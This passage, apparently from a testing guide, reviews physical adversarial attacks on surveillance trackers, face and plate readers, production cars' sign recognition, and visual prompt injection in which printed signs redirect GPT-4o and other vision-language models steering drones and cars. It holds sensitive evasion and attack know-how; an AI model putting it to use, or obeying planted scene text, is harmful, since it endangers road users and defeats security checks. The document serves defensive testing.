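In digital tests with ByteTrack on MOT17, a public set of pedestrian videos, the hiding patch by Thys and colleagues scored 76.7% on a measure that counts both false boxes and identity switches. Its identity obfuscation rate was only 7.4%, so an attack can badly disrupt detection while leaving most identities intact. The *PapMOT* pattern scored 89.6% on the first measure and had an identity obfuscation rate of 79.5%. The 79.5% is a favourable result because the researchers also used MOT17 to design the pattern. On MOT20, which shows denser crowds, the pattern's identity obfuscation rate was 53.9%.

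The physical tests in *PapMOT* are mostly individual examples using patterned boards 50 cm square. In one, the walker's assigned identity changed within 30 frames, but white, black and photographic boards of the same size did not cause this. The patterns worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, and generally only within about 15 degrees of facing it. A camera five metres up would therefore be hard to fool, because it would view a chest-high board from nearly 70 degrees above by the time the board came within 4.1 metres of the lens.

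Someone can also confuse a tracker just by the way they walk, as Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) showed in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*. A tracker usually matches its predicted positions to the new detection boxes by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance, where 0 means two boxes are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. If person A stops abruptly beside person B, A's track predicts a position further ahead, near B. The correct pairing might then have distances of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, a total of 1.1. The swapped pairing might have distances of 0.4 and 0.2, a total of 0.6, so the tracker swaps their identities.

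The researchers tried two manoeuvres with sudden changes of speed, 40 times each, under a rooftop camera. They compared the results with ordinary crossings, in which trackers sometimes swap people even without an attack.

| Tracker | Similar clothes: manoeuvre | Similar clothes: ordinary crossing | Different clothes: manoeuvre | Different clothes: ordinary crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% | 14% | 22.5% | 10% |
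| ByteTrack | 40% | 12% | 30% | 8% |
| SORT | 30% | 8% | 32.5% | 6% |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% | 6% | 32.5% | 6% |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| StrongSORT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of tracker made more difference than the clothes. Deep OC-SORT, BoT-SORT and StrongSORT all compare appearance as well as movement, but only BoT-SORT and StrongSORT resisted the attack well. Wang and colleagues suggest that StrongSORT's more flexible model of movement helped. StrongSORT was also the slowest of the six trackers, which matters on a busy concourse. The attack still swapped identities in 84% of runs against StrongSORT in simulation, where a program controlled the attacker's steps and every bounding box was accurate.

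An operator can repeat this test with only two members of staff. They should test the ordinary crossings first, because a tracker that often swaps people by accident needs replacing or retuning even if nobody attacks it. Extra cameras or depth sensors can help separate overlapping people. Retuning the tracker to expect sudden stops may cause more mistakes with people who walk normally.

### Thermal and combined cameras

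Thermal cameras form images from heat, so an ordinary print largely disappears if it is as warm as the surrounding fabric. Attackers need to change the heat pattern, and Dela Cruz and colleagues list experiments with small bulbs, stickers, special clothing and heated blocks. Some sites combine thermal and visible-light cameras, and a printed shirt alone is unlikely to defeat both.

Several of the *PapMOT* researchers later made a T-shirt for this case, described in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It has heating pads under a patterned layer, which is covered with dye that is black when cool and clear when warm. A guard checking clothing at the entrance would see a plain black T-shirt. Within 50 seconds of the wearer switching on the heat, the shirt shows one pattern to visible-light cameras and another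 to thermal cameras.

In digital tests on one visible and one infrared dataset, the patterns hid 38% to 54% of people from four visible-light detectors and 80% to 89% from the infrared versions. The researchers also report physical success above 80%, but they present their walks through a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street as examples and do not give the number of trials for each detector. The physical rate is far above the digital rate for visible images, which is odd because the printed T-shirts did worse in the physical world. The heated shirt worked against visible cameras at up to about 30 metres and within 35 degrees, and beyond that distance only the infrared effect remained.

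How a system combines its cameras' results matters as much as either detector. Suppose the digital rates for YOLOv3, 54% in visible light and 85% in infrared, applied to the same people. If the software raises an alarm when either camera detects someone, it would miss between 40% and 54% of them, depending on how often both cameras miss the same person. If it requires both cameras to detect the person, it would miss between 85% and 100%. Testers should record the two results together for every walk, because separate averages cannot narrow these ranges.

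### Do wearable patterns defeat surveillance?

Experiments show that a garment can hide its wearer from a particular detector, in many frames, when the pattern appears in the image at a suitable size and angle. This is much narrower than the earlier expectation of Thys and colleagues that a T-shirt print could make someone "virtually invisible for automatic surveillance cameras". None of the success rates quoted here for garments and boards comes from a finished CCTV product, and most of the designers had access to the detector they attacked or to a similar one.

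A passenger crossing a station has to pass several cameras. If a garment has an 80% chance of preventing a track at each one, and the results are independent, the chance of passing five cameras without being tracked is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance may be higher if all five use the same detector, and lower if some film her from behind. Even if no camera tracked her, the footage would remain, and a person reviewing it later would see her plainly. A pattern on the chest also does not stop a separate model from matching her face.

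The claim is more plausible for an unstaffed warehouse where a single camera triggers the only alarm. The intruder needs to fool only that camera, can measure its height and angle from outside, and may be able to buy the same model to practise on. Operators of such sites should test garments before operators of large, staffed networks do. A second camera at a different angle, running a different detector, would remove much of the intruder's advantage.

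### Face matching: evasion and impersonation

In face matching, evasion requires lowering the match score, while impersonation requires raising it. Suppose a wanted passenger normally scores 0.75 against her watchlist photograph and the threshold is 0.64. She has to lower her score by a little over 0.11. An impostor who scores 0.20 against the same photograph has to gain 0.44, and the change has to make him resemble one particular face. Triggering a false alert for anyone on the watchlist is easier, because the software compares him with every photograph on it. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier.

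When one frame above the match threshold is enough for an alert, an evader has to succeed in every usable frame, while an impostor has to succeed in only one. Suppose each attack is tried over 50 frames with independent results. An accessory that hides a face in 98% of frames would prevent an alert on only 36% of passes, while one that makes the wearer match a chosen person in 2% of frames would cause a false alert on 64%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so their results are not independent, and this calculation underestimates the evader's success and overestimates the impostor's. Some products also require a match in several frames, so the tester needs to know whether that setting is on.

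Little public evidence exists about installed systems. Thys and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed spectacle frames fooled face recognition. Doan and colleagues fooled a research model with flower patches. The public tests of NeoFace and Apollo 4 did not cover evasion or impersonation. The survey by Dela Cruz and colleagues concentrates on detection, tracking and infrared cameras, and has no category for face matching.

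An operator can fill part of this gap by running a test with volunteers on a test watchlist. Each volunteer walks past the camera in four ways (normally, looking down, wearing plain glasses and wearing patterned glasses), and the operator counts how many passes of each kind produce an alert. If looking down prevents as many alerts as the patterned glasses do, a lower or additional camera is a better investment than a defence against patterns.

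With 100 passes of each kind, a fall in recognition from 85% to 70% would be about 2.6 times its standard error. That calculation assumes the passes are independent, so recruiting more volunteers is safer than having a few walk past repeatedly. For impersonation, the volunteer wearing the accessory stays off the watchlist, and the operator counts alerts that name the intended person. The test should also record whether staff accept the match when they see the two pictures side by side.

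### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader finds the plate, reads its characters and usually looks for an exact match on a list. If it reads each of seven characters correctly 99% of the time, independently, it reads the whole plate correctly 93% of the time. If one character becomes ambiguous and the reader gets it right only half the time, the figure falls to 47%. An attacker can therefore evade an exact match by making the reader get one character wrong, but to impersonate a particular vehicle they need every character to match that vehicle's plate.

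Many plate readers combine several frames of the same vehicle, so tests should count each passage past the camera as one result. Testers drive known vehicles past the camera by day, at night and in rain, with clean plates and with ordinary dirt. They count passages with no reading, passages with a wrong reading, and wrong readings that match an entry on the list. The last are the most serious because they can send police after the wrong driver. Software that accepts near matches will find more listed vehicles whose plates were misread, but will also lead police to stop more innocent drivers.

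A fault may also be inside the camera. Costin describes how malicious software could blur chosen faces or number plates, or stop recording when a coded image appears on a shirt or car. Researchers have built similar software for a full-body scanner, where a secret image stopped the scanner from detecting prohibited items. Image processing can also change characters without an attacker. Costin gives the example of office scanners that altered numbers in documents.

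Tests with ordinary vehicles would miss malicious software that activates only for one particular plate. The operator can compare the camera's readings with those from a second camera, made by another company and connected to a separate recorder. If the two cameras regularly give different readings for the same vehicle but matching readings for other traffic, the operator should inspect the software in both as well as clean the lenses.

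## Testing vehicle perception on the road

Unlike a fixed number-plate camera, a car's camera moves towards the things it has to recognise. A road sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the picture within seconds, and the car may act on it at any point in between. Testers therefore need to know at what distances an attack works, and then whether it makes the car do the wrong thing.

### What to measure at the model and in the car

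Testers can start by testing the model alone. They film the approach to a sign or dummy using the same type of camera as the car, run the video through the model, and calculate the error rate for each five-metre stretch. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, five metres gives only seven or eight nearly identical frames, so testers need to repeat the approach several times.

The second stage uses the whole car on a closed track. One drive-past is then one trial.

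| Target | Error in the model | Error in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | Share of frames with a missing, false or wrong sign | Share of drive-pasts with a wrong display, speed or stop |
| Lane | Angle or distance between the predicted and true lane | Greatest distance from the lane's centre; share of runs that cross a line |
| Pedestrian or vehicle | Share of frames missed; distance at first steady detection | Speed on reaching the dummy |
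| Empty road | False boxes and how long they last | Share of runs with braking; speed lost |

As in the garment tests, each attack needs a control, which here is an ordinary print of the same size in the same place. It also needs runs with the unaltered object. Yan and Yin also list trajectory prediction, lidar and the software that works out the car's position as targets of adversarial examples, so a full programme would include tests beyond those in this table. Models that read text in a scene need separate tests, which the next section covers.

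### Thirty attacks on four production cars

Most published attacks on sign recognition were tested only on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested three of these attacks on four production cars. The researchers listed five possible cars (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the makers not to reveal which four they used.

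RP2, SIB and FTE are all hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a real sign. The researchers chose them because their inventors had shown that the printed patterns could transfer between models. The researchers made patterns with each method on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of function, method and surrogate.

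The researchers drove each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sun, starting about 50 metres from the sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Function | Combinations that worked | Drive-pasts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
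| Car 3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| All | 2 of 30 | 6 of 90 (6.67%) |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three drives. Each attack failed when made on the other's surrogate model. FTE never worked, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed production car.

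In the original papers, the three methods had transferred to other models 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% of the time, an average of 51.6%. The fall to 6.67% is large, but some of it may come from a stricter measure. The earlier papers generally counted video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted drive-pasts and checked whether the car showed the sign when the driver needed it.

Three drives per combination is a small sample. An attack that works on 37% of drives would still succeed on all three about 5% of the time, and one that works on 63% would fail on all three just as often. The 84 failures together are good evidence against a general weakness in these cars, but a single "0 of 3" is weak evidence about one attack on one car. More runs would have taken so long that the sunlight changed, making the results harder to compare.

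None of the attacks' inventors had published their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. On research models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB performed better, at 84.5% compared with 60.5%. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the attacks' failures on the cars.

The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This is probably too high, because they counted every car sold by all five possible brands but tested one model from each of four. Other models from the same brand may use different cameras or software.

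### How a car's memory changes the odds

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars stored signs by location. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present every time and discarded it only after passing the spot. Car 1 never retained it. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds after last detecting it.

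This "spatial memorization" makes sense for a driver, because a speed limit starts at the sign and a stop sign still applies if a lorry briefly blocks the view. It also changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the car could detect and store a sign, and the attack works at each with probability p₁, p₂ and so on. If the moments are independent:

hiding succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

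appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

A hiding attack has to work every time, because the car stores a sign in memory after one correct detection. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that is not there, has to work only once. Over 20 detection attempts, a hiding attack that works on each attempt with probability 0.9 succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that works on each attempt with probability only 0.1 succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

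| Detection moments | Hiding, 0.9 at each | Appearing, 0.1 at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The number of moments falls as speed rises, because it is roughly the distance over which the car can see the sign divided by the distance the car travels while storing one detection. The cars took at most a second to store a sign. If they took the full second, a 50-metre approach would contain about 22 moments at 5 mph and about four at 30 mph. The slow drives on the car-park roof therefore made hiding attacks unusually hard, and a sticker that failed there might work at normal road speed.

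Like missed frames at the station, detection moments on a real drive are not independent. If an attack worked either at every moment of a drive or at none, the probabilities would stay at 90% and 10% no matter how long the approach was. Real results should usually fall between these figures and those in the table.

Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to frame-by-frame results from research models, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2 hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average, but its estimated success over a whole approach was only 6.6%. It worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres, so the car would have detected and stored the sign at that range. SIB had an estimated success rate of 45% for hiding a sign, compared with 88% for an appearing attack by the same inventors. These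 estimates fell to 12% and 64% when the patterns were used against other models.

Memory cannot explain all the failures on the real cars. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory for stop signs, while Car 2, the only car that any attack fooled, did have it. The researchers call memory one potential major factor, so many of the attacks may still have failed because they transferred poorly to the makers' private models. The researchers could not determine why Car 2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable.

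### Posters that cars read as signs

A year later, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported an appearing attack that worked on production cars 97% of the time. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to make posters that look like adverts or street art to people but that a sign detector identifies as a particular sign.

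They tested it on two cars from leading brands. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and another a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers placed the poster either directly ahead of the car or to one side, and drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon. A passenger watched the car's screens for the false sign. Between runs, they moved the car away until its memory had cleared.

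The paper reports ten runs per arrangement but no total. The 97% success rate probably reflects a single failure, since 29 successes in 30 runs would be 97% and 39 in 40 would be 97.5%. The paper's other main figure, 83.3%, is an average over video frames recorded up to 30 metres from the posters and fed to a research model. It covers several angles, light levels and sign types, and is not directly comparable with the 97%.

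The type of attack could explain much of the gap between 97% and 6.67%. To reach 97% overall across 20 independent moments, an appearing attack would need only a 16% chance of success at each moment, while a hiding attack would need 99.8%.

The two studies also used different signs and different methods of making the patterns, and may have used different cars. The DiffSign posters transferred unusually well between research models. A stop-sign poster made on YOLOv5 worked in 64% to 100% of frames on six other detectors, so it would probably have done well even without the effect of the car's memory. To separate these causes, testers would have to make hiding and appearing attacks by the same method and test both on the same car.

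The account of the car tests includes no drives past ordinary posters. Such a control would have shown how often these cars misread harmless pictures, although a false "Children Crossing" sign is unlikely to come from chance alone. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find the posters odd without recognising them as an attack.

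### What the percentages count

In an earlier test, described in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed-limit signs to try to make a production car read one limit as another. They made about 1,500 designs, showed them on a television screen to a camera at various angles, and kept about 100 that reliably fooled a second research model. They picked some of these by hand and printed them at full size. They then drove a car past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h on an Israeli test track and read the car's sign recognition output from its internal data network.

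About 40% of the printed signs whose designs had passed the screening fooled the car, most of them on almost every lap. Without the screening, the researchers had expected fewer than 5% of designs to transfer. The 40% includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a success. They counted no response as a failure, although it would have been a success in a hiding attack.

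| Test | Attack | Unit | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues, one car | Changing a speed limit | Printed designs that passed screening | About 40% |
| Wang and colleagues, four cars | Hiding a sign | Drive-pasts, over 30 combinations | 6.67% |
| Ma and colleagues, two cars | Making a sign appear | Drive-pasts, ten per arrangement | 97% |

The success of an attack that changes a sign also depends on which reading the car remembers. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from a distance, where the sign appears small. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work over the last few metres. A tester can find out which rule a car follows by showing it two genuine speed limits, one after the other, at the same spot.

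An attacker who owns the same model of car could do this screening on the car itself. A low average over many designs is therefore less reassuring if even one design works on every drive, as two did on Car 2.

### Road patterns and lane keeping

Lane-keeping software estimates where the lane runs and steers towards its centre. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack on this software that uses road patches printed to look like dirt. The pattern shifts the predicted lane to the left, and the car follows it. Unlike the traffic-cone backdoor described earlier, the attack does not require tampering with the training data. It targets Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises.

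According to Morgulis and colleagues, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent found that heavily blurring a lane marking could stop a Tesla from detecting it, and that stickers on the road could create a false lane. At the time, the Tencent team had not demonstrated the false lane in real driving. They also set off the automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car, so functions other than steering and braking may need testing too.

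The danger depends on the size of the error and how long it lasts. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), a steady heading error of one degree moves it sideways by

20 × sin 1° ≈ 0.35 metres per second

If the software steers a car slightly off course, the car would reach the lane line after about 2.6 seconds, having travelled 52 metres. An attentive driver may correct the steering by then. With an error of five degrees, the car would reach the line in about half a second, and few drivers would react in time. A short patch that misleads the software for only a few frames may have no effect, because the software finds the real lane again and steers back.

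Testers can lay a removable sheet bearing the attack pattern on a closed track and measure how far the car strays from its normal path. Sheets with ordinary dirt or repair marks serve as controls. Testers should vary the speed, because at higher speeds the car's camera captures the pattern for less time, but the car moves further sideways for the same steering error. The tests should also include bends, where the car is already steering and the lane markings may be partly out of view.

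### False objects for camera-based 3D detection

A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so software that turns camera pictures into a three-dimensional map has to infer distance from cues such as an object's size and where it seems to touch the road. A flat pattern can imitate some of these cues. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a poster that blends into the road surface and makes such software detect an object where the poster lies. Its designers report that it works across detectors and scenes, and they also tested it physically.

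Another attack, SABER, places specially designed objects in the surroundings rather than on the target vehicle. It made several detectors less accurate, apparently because they relied heavily on the surrounding scene. Testing only the area around a pedestrian or vehicle could therefore miss an attack whose pattern is several metres away.

Patterns can also hide real vehicles. In one experiment in the survey, a printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from YOLOv3. In another, researchers used a scale model and a driving simulator to show that a camouflage pattern could mislead vehicle detectors. These experiments tested only the detectors, so they do not show whether a production car would fail to brake. Testers can check this by putting the pattern on a soft dummy vehicle and measuring the test car's speed when it reaches the dummy.

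The tester should record each false object's estimated distance as well as its label. A false car 60 metres away in the next lane may have no effect, while one 10 metres ahead in the same lane could cause an emergency stop. An object that lasts for one frame may disappear before the tracker accepts it.

### Attacks with light

Light can alter the camera's picture without leaving anything on the sign. In *GhostImage* (2020), Man, Li and Gerdes used lens flare, the faint shapes that appear when bright light bounces between the parts of a lens. They found that a projector can put a coloured pattern inside one of these shapes, and that an attacker can predict where the shape will appear in the picture from the projector's position. The projector can stand to one side, even outside the camera's view, while the flare covers a sign in the picture. The projector's bright light also makes the camera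 reduce its exposure, which darkens the real scene and makes the flare stand out more.

Distance severely limits the attack. At twice the distance, the lens catches a quarter as much of the projected picture, so the pattern loses detail. In the laboratory, attackers who knew the type of camera but not the classifier could create a chosen sign in 41% of trials at one metre and 10% at five metres. Changing a real sign into a chosen one worked in 33% of trials at one metre and never at five. Patterns designed with full knowledge of the classifier succeeded much more often.

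The outdoor test used such patterns, with the camera on a car's bonnet and the projector about four metres away on the kerb.

| Time of day | Light level | Real sign changed into the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 lux | 0% |
| Dusk | 4,000 lux | 51% |
| Night, headlights on | 30 lux | 42.9% |

At dusk and at night, the attack always succeeded in getting a stop sign classified as any of three other signs, including a yield sign. Man and colleagues suggest that a more powerful projector could make the attack work in daylight, but they did not show this.

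The researchers gave the pictures to a research classifier that could recognise only eight signs, and assumed that other software had already found the relevant part of each picture. The results therefore show how light can affect a camera and classifier, but not how a production car would respond. Movement also makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to keep the projector aimed at the car's camera lens, and a car at 30 mph covers four metres in 0.3 seconds. Aiming would be easier from the vehicle ahead because the distance between the two vehicles changes slowly.

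A fixed camera is an easier target. The same researchers tested the attack on an indoor security camera from one metre away, using six pictures on a monitor. The classifier mislabelled all six under every pattern. This was a small test with a known classifier, but CCTV operators should include stray and coloured light in their checks.

GhostStripe, another attack in Gupta and Passerone's survey, uses flickering LEDs to exploit the camera sensor's line-by-line readout and put coloured stripes across the sign in the image. The flicker is too fast for the eye, so people see steady light, and the attack's designers report that it consistently misleads sign recognition. Its effect should depend strongly on the exposure time. If each line collects light for longer than a full cycle of flicker, the bright and dark phases average out and the stripes fade. Testers should therefore use the production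 camera with its normal automatic exposure, because a phone or a laboratory camera may record quite different stripes.

Retroreflective patches work at night because, like the material on safety jackets, they send light back towards its source. The pattern is bright in the car's headlights but inconspicuous by day, so an inspector who checks the sign at noon could miss it. Testers can check for these patches by driving past the sign at night with dipped and full beams, and by photographing it from the car's camera position with the headlights on and off. Sunlight can also cause errors. In another experiment, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier identified it as 80 km/h.

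Phantom attacks are appearing attacks that use a projector or an electronic display to show a pedestrian, a vehicle or a false speed limit. They can make a car brake hard or exceed the real limit. If the car remembers signs by location, showing a false one briefly may be enough to fool it. Testers should vary how long the image lasts, starting with a fraction of a second, and check whether the car still acts on it after it disappears.

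### From a wrong reading to a wrong manoeuvre

A false sign on the dashboard doesn't necessarily make the car brake, so Ma and colleagues tested braking in a driving simulator. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with the DiffSign poster, but never with posters made by three earlier methods. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In a comparison on real video, DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres, and SIB, one of the earlier methods, from only about 15.

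The range at which a car detects a false stop sign matters because the car needs distance to stop. Leaving out any delay, that distance is the car's speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. From 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, a comfortable stop at 3 metres per second squared takes about 30 metres, and a hard stop at 6 takes about 15. If the car first detects the false sign at ten metres, the sign may appear on the display but too late for a normal stop. An attack can therefore succeed by the measure used in the production-car tests without stopping the car.

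For a hidden pedestrian, the important distance is how far away she is when the car finally detects her. Suppose the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard from 30 mph.

| First steady detection | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 22 metres | 0 mph |
| 20 metres | about 10 mph |
| 15 metres | about 20 mph |
| Under 6 metres | 30 mph |

In this example, a pattern that hides her only beyond 22 metres does no harm, but one that hides her until she is 15 metres away leads to a serious collision, even though the detector finds her in every frame after that. Averaging over all frames could make the second pattern look weak.

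False braking mainly endangers the vehicle behind. If its driver brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap shrinks by

gap lost = speed lost by the car in front × delay

Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 25 metres (one second) apart. The front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a phantom object, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes for one second, it slows by 6 metres per second and the gap shrinks by 9 metres. If it brakes for three seconds, avoiding a collision would take 27 metres, which is more than the gap, so the vehicles collide. How long a false detection lasts is therefore as important as how often it happens.

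### Radar, lidar, maps and the driver

Many cars combine the camera with other sensors. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures shape with laser pulses. A pedestrian projected onto the road has no body for lidar to measure, and a poster on the road looks flat to it. But neither sensor can normally read the number on a speed-limit sign, so a car that has radar and lidar may still depend on its camera for signs. Wang and colleagues confirmed sign recognition in 13 car brands and found that the manuals and websites of 12 of them mention only cameras for that function.

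As with thermal and visible-light cameras, hiding an obstacle is harder if the car brakes when either sensor detects one than if it waits for both to agree. But braking on either sensor's detection makes it easier to create a phantom obstacle, because the attacker has to fool only one sensor. Testers again need each sensor's output as well as the combined decision.

Some attacks target the combination of camera and lidar data. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, named after the wedge-shaped space in front of a camera. An object in the picture could lie at many distances within its wedge. An attacker can add false lidar points inside a real object's wedge so that the data from both sensors appear consistent with an object at the wrong distance. The attack's designers tested it on five models with three ways of combining camera and lidar data, and on models that use lidar alone.

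A physical object can also affect the camera and lidar at once, because its surface changes the camera image and its shape changes the laser returns. The survey includes 3D-printed objects designed to defeat combined camera and lidar perception, and others that lidar software mistook for vehicles. Such attacks usually take more skill or equipment than printing a poster. But adding a second sensor offers less protection than a fully independent check would, because an attacker can design one object to fool both sensors.

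A car can use map data to supply a speed limit when the sign is hidden, or to flag a reading that is probably false, such as 5 km/h on a motorway. Map data did not affect the four-car study, because the signs stood on a car-park roof where no map would show them. The same stickers might have less effect at a mapped junction if the car also uses map data to identify signs. But maps go out of date, and a car that always put map data ahead of signs would ignore temporary limits at roadworks. Tests should therefore include a place where the map and the real sign agree, one where they differ, and one with no map data.

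The earlier risk ratings were based on the assumptions that a supervising driver would notice a misread sign but might not react in time if the car braked for a false pedestrian. Testers can check both assumptions in a driving simulator by introducing the error without warning and timing the response. A test driver on a track expects the attack and will probably react faster than an ordinary driver would. For a car with no driver, testers should count every uncorrected manoeuvre.

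## Testing models that read text in the scene

The sign readers in those tests recognise a fixed list of signs. A vision-language model can also read a hand-painted "road closed" board or a notice taped to a station door. Developers want this ability because nobody can collect training pictures of every unusual situation. The same ability means the model may follow an instruction that someone writes on a sheet of paper.

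Researchers use the term visual prompt injection for attacks in which text in the scene acts as an instruction to the model. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, such as "What should the car do next?" The model converts the prompt and the camera picture into vectors and processes them together, without a reliable marker to separate its owner's words from those on a stranger's sign. The attack works through the meaning of the words, so it can succeed even when the model reads the sign correctly. A conventional detector may mistake a sticker for a speed limit sign, but it cannot be misled by the meaning of a written message such as "the crossing is clear."

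### CHAI: signs that redirect drones and cars

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), presented at the SaTML security conference in 2026, tested such signs in three tasks on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download. In the first task, a drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing, and the attacker's sign was on the crowded one. The second used DriveLM, driving software that prompts a model with questions about pictures from six cameras. The third used CloudTrack, drone software set to find a particular police force's patrol car, and the attacker put lettering on a civilian car.

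The attacker could query the model and knew its prompt but not its internals. A language model proposed short phrases and was told which ones had worked. A search program then chose the combination of phrase and colours for the sign that succeeded on the most pictures. The researchers added the signs digitally, to real street photographs for DriveLM and to simulated scenes for the drones. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures not used to design the sign.

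| Task | GPT-4o: no sign | GPT-4o: sign | InternVL: no sign | InternVL: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

In the driving task, InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of the 51 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign, but a sign could change its answer more easily, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. The introduction gives a rate of 95.5% for CloudTrack, but the highest rate in the paper's results tables is 92.5%.

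The main comparison was with SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs separate text for each picture. On the pictures used for design, SceneTAP redirected GPT-4o in 6% of landing trials, compared with 73% for CHAI, and in 77% of police-car trials, compared with 92% for CHAI. The researchers also tried an ordinary adversarial patch without words on the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% when it covered 64%. That test used a third model, LLaVA, so the comparison is only rough.

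The choice of words mattered most, but appearance mattered too. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time, those with well-chosen words in plain colours 26%, and those with well-chosen words in optimised colours 73%. If a single black-and-white sign has no effect, the tester therefore has little evidence that the model resists such attacks.

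The researchers also tested printed signs with a small robotic car while another robot blocked its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4% of trials. This rose to 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with one beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively. The evaluation used photographs taken from different positions and in different light, so these rates appear to measure the models' commands rather than collisions. The control scenes had no sign, not even a harmless one. In one example, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and noted the risk of a crash, but concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

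A simulated drone that flew the whole approach landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when a sign was there, and in none when there was no sign. In another example, a planted sign made GPT-4o recommend a left turn even though a real stop sign was in view.

### How close the sign has to be

The attacker in CHAI knows what the model has been asked, while the attacker in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) knows little more than the system's public name. In a small experiment with four models, two followed a general written command, none followed one addressed to a different name, and all four followed one that used their assigned name.

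The researchers tested ten models in simulation, then six of them on a camera-equipped ground vehicle indoors and outdoors. In the main navigation test on the vehicle, the printed-text attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Distance and angle sharply reduced the effect.

| Position of the text | Success across the six models |
|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 81–99% |
| 4 metres away | 36–71% |
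| 5 metres away | 5–36% |
| Facing the camera | 67–99% |
| Turned 45° | 53–82% |
| Turned 60° | 3–31% |

The paper describes the attack as highly robust to viewpoint, but the last row contradicts this. At 30 mph, a car covers the final five metres in under 0.4 seconds, so the sheet tested would probably have little effect on it. A larger board removes that protection, because one three times as wide and high looks the same at 12 metres as the original did at four.

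Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the model's answer. An answer such as "I will ignore the sign telling me to stop" would count if the target word were "stop". Their percentages therefore measure influence over the model's text, which may differ from influence over the vehicle.

### Genuine signs and planted ones

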